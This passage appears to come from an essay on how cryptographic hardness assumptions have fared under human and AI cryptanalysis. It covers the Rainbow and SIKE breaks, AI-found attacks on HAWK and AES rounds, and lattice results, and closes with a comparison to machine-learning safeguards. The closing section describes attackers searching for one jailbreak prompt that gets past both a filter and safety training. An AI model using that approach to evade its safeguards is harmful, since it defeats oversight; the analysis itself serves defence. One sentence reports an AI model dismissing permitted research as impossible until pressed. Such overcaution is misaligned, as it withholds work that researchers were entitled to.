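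Secrecy also keeps out people who would report flaws. TETRA's most serious flaw for police forces affects all of its ciphers. An attacker can trick a radio into encrypting two messages with the same random-looking sequence, then use what is known of one message to read the other. Meijer and colleagues found that anyone could have spotted the flaw in the public part of the standard, and they suspect that the secrecy around the rest discouraged people from looking.

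## How hardness assumptions have fared under cryptanalysis by people and by AI

ETSI kept TETRA's ciphers secret and so gave up the outside scrutiny that most confidence in ciphers depends on. Nobody has proved that breaking a practical cipher takes an infeasible amount of computation, so cryptographers judge a hardness assumption mainly by how well it has survived attempts to refute it. Some assumptions have failed badly, and in 2026 AI systems began to test such assumptions much faster than people had.

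### Contests and prizes

NIST chooses many of its standards through open contests. Teams publish full specifications and working code, and anyone, including rival teams, can try to break them over several rounds. The contest that produced AES ran from 1997 to 2000 and started with 15 ciphers. In 2016 NIST opened another for public-key schemes that would resist quantum computers. Cloudflare's *NIST's first post-quantum standards* (2024) reports 82 submissions. NIST chose four of them in 2022 and published the first three standards in August 2024.

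Fluri and colleagues' benchmark includes 183 entries from four NIST contests, and 47 of them have known practical attacks. Nearly all of the 47 had dropped out by the end of the second round. A break at that stage exposes no messages because the scheme is not yet in use.

Some schemes also carry a prize for breaking them. Microsoft offered $50,000 for breaking a small version of SIKE, one of the post-quantum entries. A prize gives outsiders a reason to try and defines success in advance. An unclaimed prize is weaker evidence, since a thief or a spy agency might gain far more by using a break than by reporting it.

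### Rainbow and SIKE

In 2022, attacks run on ordinary computers broke two schemes that had advanced far in the post-quantum contest. Rainbow, a signature scheme from 2005, relied on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations at once. It was one of three signature finalists when Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, published an attack that February. The attack took an average of 53 hours on a laptop to recover a secret key of a size that was supposed to be about as hard to break as AES-128.

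SIKE let two parties agree on a key using secret maps between elliptic curves. NIST advanced it to a fourth round in July 2022. Later that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven published an attack that took about an hour on one processor core and solved Microsoft's challenge in minutes. The attack combined a theorem from 1997 with information SIKE's users had to publish about where their secret map sent certain points. It did not provide a fast way to recover secret maps without that information.

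Larger keys could have kept Rainbow secure, because the work required for the attack still grew exponentially, but Rainbow's keys were already bulky. Larger keys could not have protected SIKE, because the attack on it runs in polynomial time.

AES has lasted much longer. Cryptanalysts could already attack seven of the ten rounds of AES-128 in 2000, and no attack clearly faster than trying every key has broken more rounds since. Public-key schemes are at a disadvantage partly because they need a mathematical structure that lets anyone encrypt a message or check a signature, and attackers can study that structure too. AES does not need one, so its designers could mix the data in whatever way seemed hardest to untangle. AES has also had far more attackers, and a scheme's age is poor evidence of its security if few people have studied it closely. Rainbow was 17 years old when it was broken, and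 SIKE's design was 11.

### Attacks that AI found in July 2026

Fluri and colleagues gave five AI models 191 cryptographic schemes to attack. For each scheme, an AI agent received the source code and had to write a program that won a security game, for example by recovering a secret key. The benchmark then ran the program again with new random values, so nobody had to judge whether the attack worked.

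The models broke between 65% and 86% of the 49 schemes with known practical attacks. They could have reproduced some of these attacks from published papers, but the researchers found many successful runs that used a different method. The models also broke 6 to 12 of the remaining 142 schemes at full strength.

Two of the models independently recovered the whole 128-bit key of SpoC, an entry in NIST's contest for cryptography on small devices. They needed only two queries and exploited a design flaw that nobody had reported. Another attack exposed an error in the published security proof of KINDI, an early post-quantum entry. For two other schemes, LIMA and DAGS, the models exploited weaknesses in code where the specification omitted important details. None of these attacks required a faster solution to a famous hard problem, because a system can fail through its design, proof or software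 even if its hardness assumption is true.

The same month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. The most serious was on HAWK, a candidate in a later NIST contest for signature schemes. HAWK relies on the difficulty of recognising that two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are really the same lattice in different positions. Earlier work had proved that an attacker who could find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could break the scheme faster, but nobody knew whether HAWK's lattice had one within reach. The model found one in about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. HAWK had survived two years of expert review, and the researcher who supervised the model was not a specialist in lattices. (One AI agent had rejected the key idea as infeasible before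 another made it work.)

| Target | Best earlier attack | Attack found by the model |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256, a small test version | 2<sup>64</sup> operations | 2<sup>38</sup> operations |
| AES-128, 7 of 10 rounds | 2<sup>99</sup> operations | 200 to 800 times faster |
| LEA, 13 of 24 rounds | 2<sup>86</sup> operations | under an hour on a desktop computer |
| Serpent-128, 6 of 32 rounds | 2<sup>90</sup> operations | practical to run |

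HAWK remained impractical to attack at larger key sizes. Its designers could restore its strength by doubling its key size, but small keys were one of its main attractions. They had known about the attack since June, and withdrew HAWK 17 hours after the attack became public, according to *AI CRYPTANALYSIS / POST-QUANTUM STANDARDS* in the newsletter qtonicquantum.

At first, the model answered that nobody could improve on attacks against a cipher as well studied as AES, and a researcher had to keep prompting it to look for new ideas. Three days into its work on seven-round AES, it found a way to avoid guessing one of 256 values. The attack would still take at least 250 million years on one GPU. Two researchers spent nearly a month checking the result because nobody can run the attack to see whether it works.

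A scheme's long survival is good evidence of its security only if capable attackers spent that time trying to break it. LEA is an international standard for small devices, and no one had come close to a practical attack on 13 rounds of it until an AI system tried. AI makes it easier to examine schemes that few specialists had time for. This scrutiny can also strengthen confidence in a scheme. After about a billion tokens of output, the model had improved an attack on a shortened version of AES but made no progress against the full cipher.

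### A hypothesis that failed without changing any key sizes

In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which theorists had relied on since 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of n true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or not C". Trying every setting takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps. The hypothesis stated that no algorithm could do fundamentally better, so that every method would need at least 2<sup>εn</sup> steps for some fixed ε greater than 0. As Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, explain, the new algorithms take

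2<sup>O(n log log n / √log n)</sup>

steps. The exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, but only just. Leaving out the constant hidden by the O and using logarithms to base 2, the exponent is 0.75n when n is 2<sup>64</sup> and still 0.5n when n is 2<sup>256</sup>.

The hidden constant makes the algorithm much worse in practice. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, improved Anthropic's algorithm and calculated how large a formula must be before it overtakes the best existing methods. For formulas with as many conditions as variables, the crossover is at about 2<sup>420</sup> conditions, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is 2<sup>8.6 billion</sup> variables. Majdoddin also proved that no algorithm in a broad class containing Anthropic's could help with general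 3-SAT below about 2<sup>6000</sup> variables, so better constants alone will not make this approach useful.

Hundreds of theorems assumed the hypothesis. Because each stated its assumption, Brunner and colleagues could work out what still held after the hypothesis failed. They replaced it with a weaker one from 1990, which rules out running times such as 2<sup>n<sup>0.99</sup></sup> but allows the new algorithms. Many of the theorems hold under the weaker hypothesis with a very slightly smaller exponent.

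### The lattice papers of November 2026

ML-KEM, the encryption standard, and ML-DSA, the related signature standard, depend on the difficulty of solving linear equations that contain small errors. School algebra could solve the equations without the errors, but with hundreds of unknowns and an error in every equation, solving them was thought to take infeasibly long even on a quantum computer. To keep keys small and calculations fast, both standards use structured lattices, in which 256 numbers determine a whole 256-by-256 block of coefficients. An unstructured scheme would choose all 65,536 coefficients independently.

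On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results found by an unreleased Claude model. One gives a quantum algorithm that solves some structured problems in quasi-polynomial time, which lies between polynomial and exponential. An asymptotically faster attack can still be much slower at the sizes people use. For example, compare an exponential algorithm that takes 2<sup>n</sup> steps with a quasi-polynomial one that takes 2<sup>(log n)<sup>3</sup></sup>, a much simpler formula than the actual one. With logarithms to base 2, the quasi-polynomial algorithm takes 2<sup>512</sup> steps at n = 256, against 2<sup>256</sup> for the exponential one. At n = 4,096, it takes 2<sup>1,728</sup> steps, against 2<sup>4,096</sup>.

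In *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, Martin (2026) reports that using the discovery to attack even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> operations. The figure comes from the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers who saw the results in advance. Existing attacks need far fewer operations and are still infeasible.

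The algorithm still matters for choosing future schemes. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) explains that making each structured block larger would now add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had expected. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size at 256 and raise security by using more blocks, so the finding does not directly affect how they scale.

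The other three papers support lattice cryptography. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), the four together slightly lowered Anthropic's long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, was more worried. He told NPR, in *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), that cryptography was in "a period of enormous volatility" and that the result might point to a weakness that later work could exploit. The review group also expects people to improve the attack soon, but nobody knows whether improvements will bring it close to breaking the standards.

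Other recent attacks on lattices have had limited results, for different reasons. In *Provable Subexponential Algorithms for NIST Third-Round Lattice Families*, Gao, Han and Hu (2026) used AI tools to develop attacks for ordinary computers on problems behind all seven lattice candidates in the third round of NIST's contest. For the ML-KEM family, the exponent is roughly n/(2 ln ln n). The divisor ln ln n is 1.8 at n = 512 and 2.6 at n = 1,000,000, so the advantage grows very slowly. They found no loss of security at the sizes in use. *A Quasipolynomial Quantum Algorithm for the Vector Dihedral Coset Problem* (2026) gives a fast method, found mostly by ChatGPT, for a problem closely related to noisy linear equations. The method does not solve the equations, because it needs more quantum samples than anyone knows how to produce from them.

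### P versus NP and quantum attacks on RSA

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, according to Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026). On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic each proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains the theorem using the determinant of a table of numbers, which is ad − bc for a two-by-two table. The permanent of the same table is ad + bc. Computers can calculate large determinants quickly, but the theorem shows that no method using only additions and multiplications can calculate permanents in a polynomial number of steps. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that Aaronson felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP might not be far off.

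A proof that P ≠ NP would not show that AES or ML-KEM is secure, because it would guarantee hard instances only in the worst case. Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test* that P = NP might or might not break them, depending on how efficient the resulting algorithms were.

Cryptographers have known since 1994 that a large enough quantum computer could break RSA in polynomial time. RSA is safe from this attack because nobody has built one. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), the largest number that a quantum computer had factored without cheating was 15, whereas a common RSA key uses a 2,048-bit number. Estimates of how large the quantum computer must be keep falling. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* mentions a paper of 23 November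 2026 that used AI to make the quantum attack on RSA more efficient. Widespread rumours that month that AI had already broken RSA were false.

### Margins, mixed foundations and replacement

Cryptographers expect attacks to improve, so they include a security margin to allow for gradual progress. The time needed to attack 13 rounds of the LEA cipher fell from about 25 million years on a GPU to under an hour on a desktop, but the full cipher has another 11 rounds. The review group likewise advises organisations to use the highest security level that each application can support.

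The attack on SIKE broke the whole scheme at once, so a safety margin would not have helped its users. Combining schemes with different mathematical foundations protects against the failure of one. When Google and Cloudflare tested SIKE on real browser connections in 2019, they paired it with an elliptic-curve method, so an attacker would have had to break both. ML-KEM now protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches Cloudflare, usually in a similar pair. The elliptic-curve method would still protect the paired traffic from today's computers if someone found a fast way to break ML-KEM on them.

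The review group also wants systems in which operators can quickly replace one scheme with another, which extends Kerckhoffs's argument about keys to whole algorithms. Replacement takes preparation and can still be slow. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* lists the US government's deadlines for replacing vulnerable public-key methods: 2030 for agreeing on keys in the most important systems, 2031 for signatures in those systems, and 2035 for nearly everything else. Replacement also can't protect old messages, because someone who records encrypted traffic today can decrypt it once the method fails.

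The group asked AI companies to publish failed attacks as well as successful ones, including which systems withstood attack and how much effort each attempt took. Confidence in a cipher comes from failed attacks, so evidence of its strength is lost when they go unreported.

### Which machine-learning defences have these protections

The table compares some of the defences discussed earlier. The signed-input classifier does best, but it is a theoretical construction.

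| Defence | Ways to add margin | Replaceable? | Hardness assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier for signed inputs | Longer signatures | Yes, every input has new keys | Forging a signature is infeasible |
| Watermark from a pseudorandom code | Longer codes, up to the length of the output | Yes, for new output | Learning parity with noise is hard |
| Puzzle before each answer | Harder puzzles, which honest users must also solve | Yes | The puzzle has no shortcut |
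| Filters and safety training in a hosted model | More training or filtering, with modest effect | Yes | None |
| Safety training in an open-weight model | More training, with modest effect | Not in copies already downloaded | None |

Developers of hosted models have a useful advantage, since they can change a filter or retrain a model without asking users to do anything. But a new filter usually has the same general weakness as the old one, so blocking jailbreaks one at a time is closer to the approach of Kerckhoffs's opponents, who wanted to rely on changing keys often. Replacing SIKE with ML-KEM is different because it moves a company to another mathematical problem, which people have studied separately.

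Layering safeguards may add much less security than pairing encryption schemes. To read a message protected by both ML-KEM and an elliptic-curve method, an attacker has to solve two unrelated problems. But an attacker facing a filter and a safety-trained model can search for a single prompt that gets past both, and each partial success helps guide the search. Adding a system such as CaMeL, which restricts what an agent can do with untrusted text, comes closer to combining unrelated defences, because persuasive wording does not help an attacker get around its rules.

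Most machine-learning defences also lack a measurable safety margin. If the best known attack on a ten-round cipher breaks seven rounds, the remaining three are its margin. Existing attacks on adversarially trained classifiers already succeed on a large share of images at the strength the designers intended the classifiers to resist. Randomised smoothing can have a margin of distance, for example if its certificate covers changes of up to 1.0 and the defender expects changes of at most 0.5. This margin protects against attackers who make larger changes than expected, but it considerably reduces accuracy. Because the certificate rests on a proof, it needs no margin against better search methods.

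A stated assumption gives researchers something precise to check and, if it fails, to repair. When one of Christ and Gunn's assumptions proved false, they could keep their watermark's construction and change only its parameters. By contrast, raising k only made InstaHide easier to attack.
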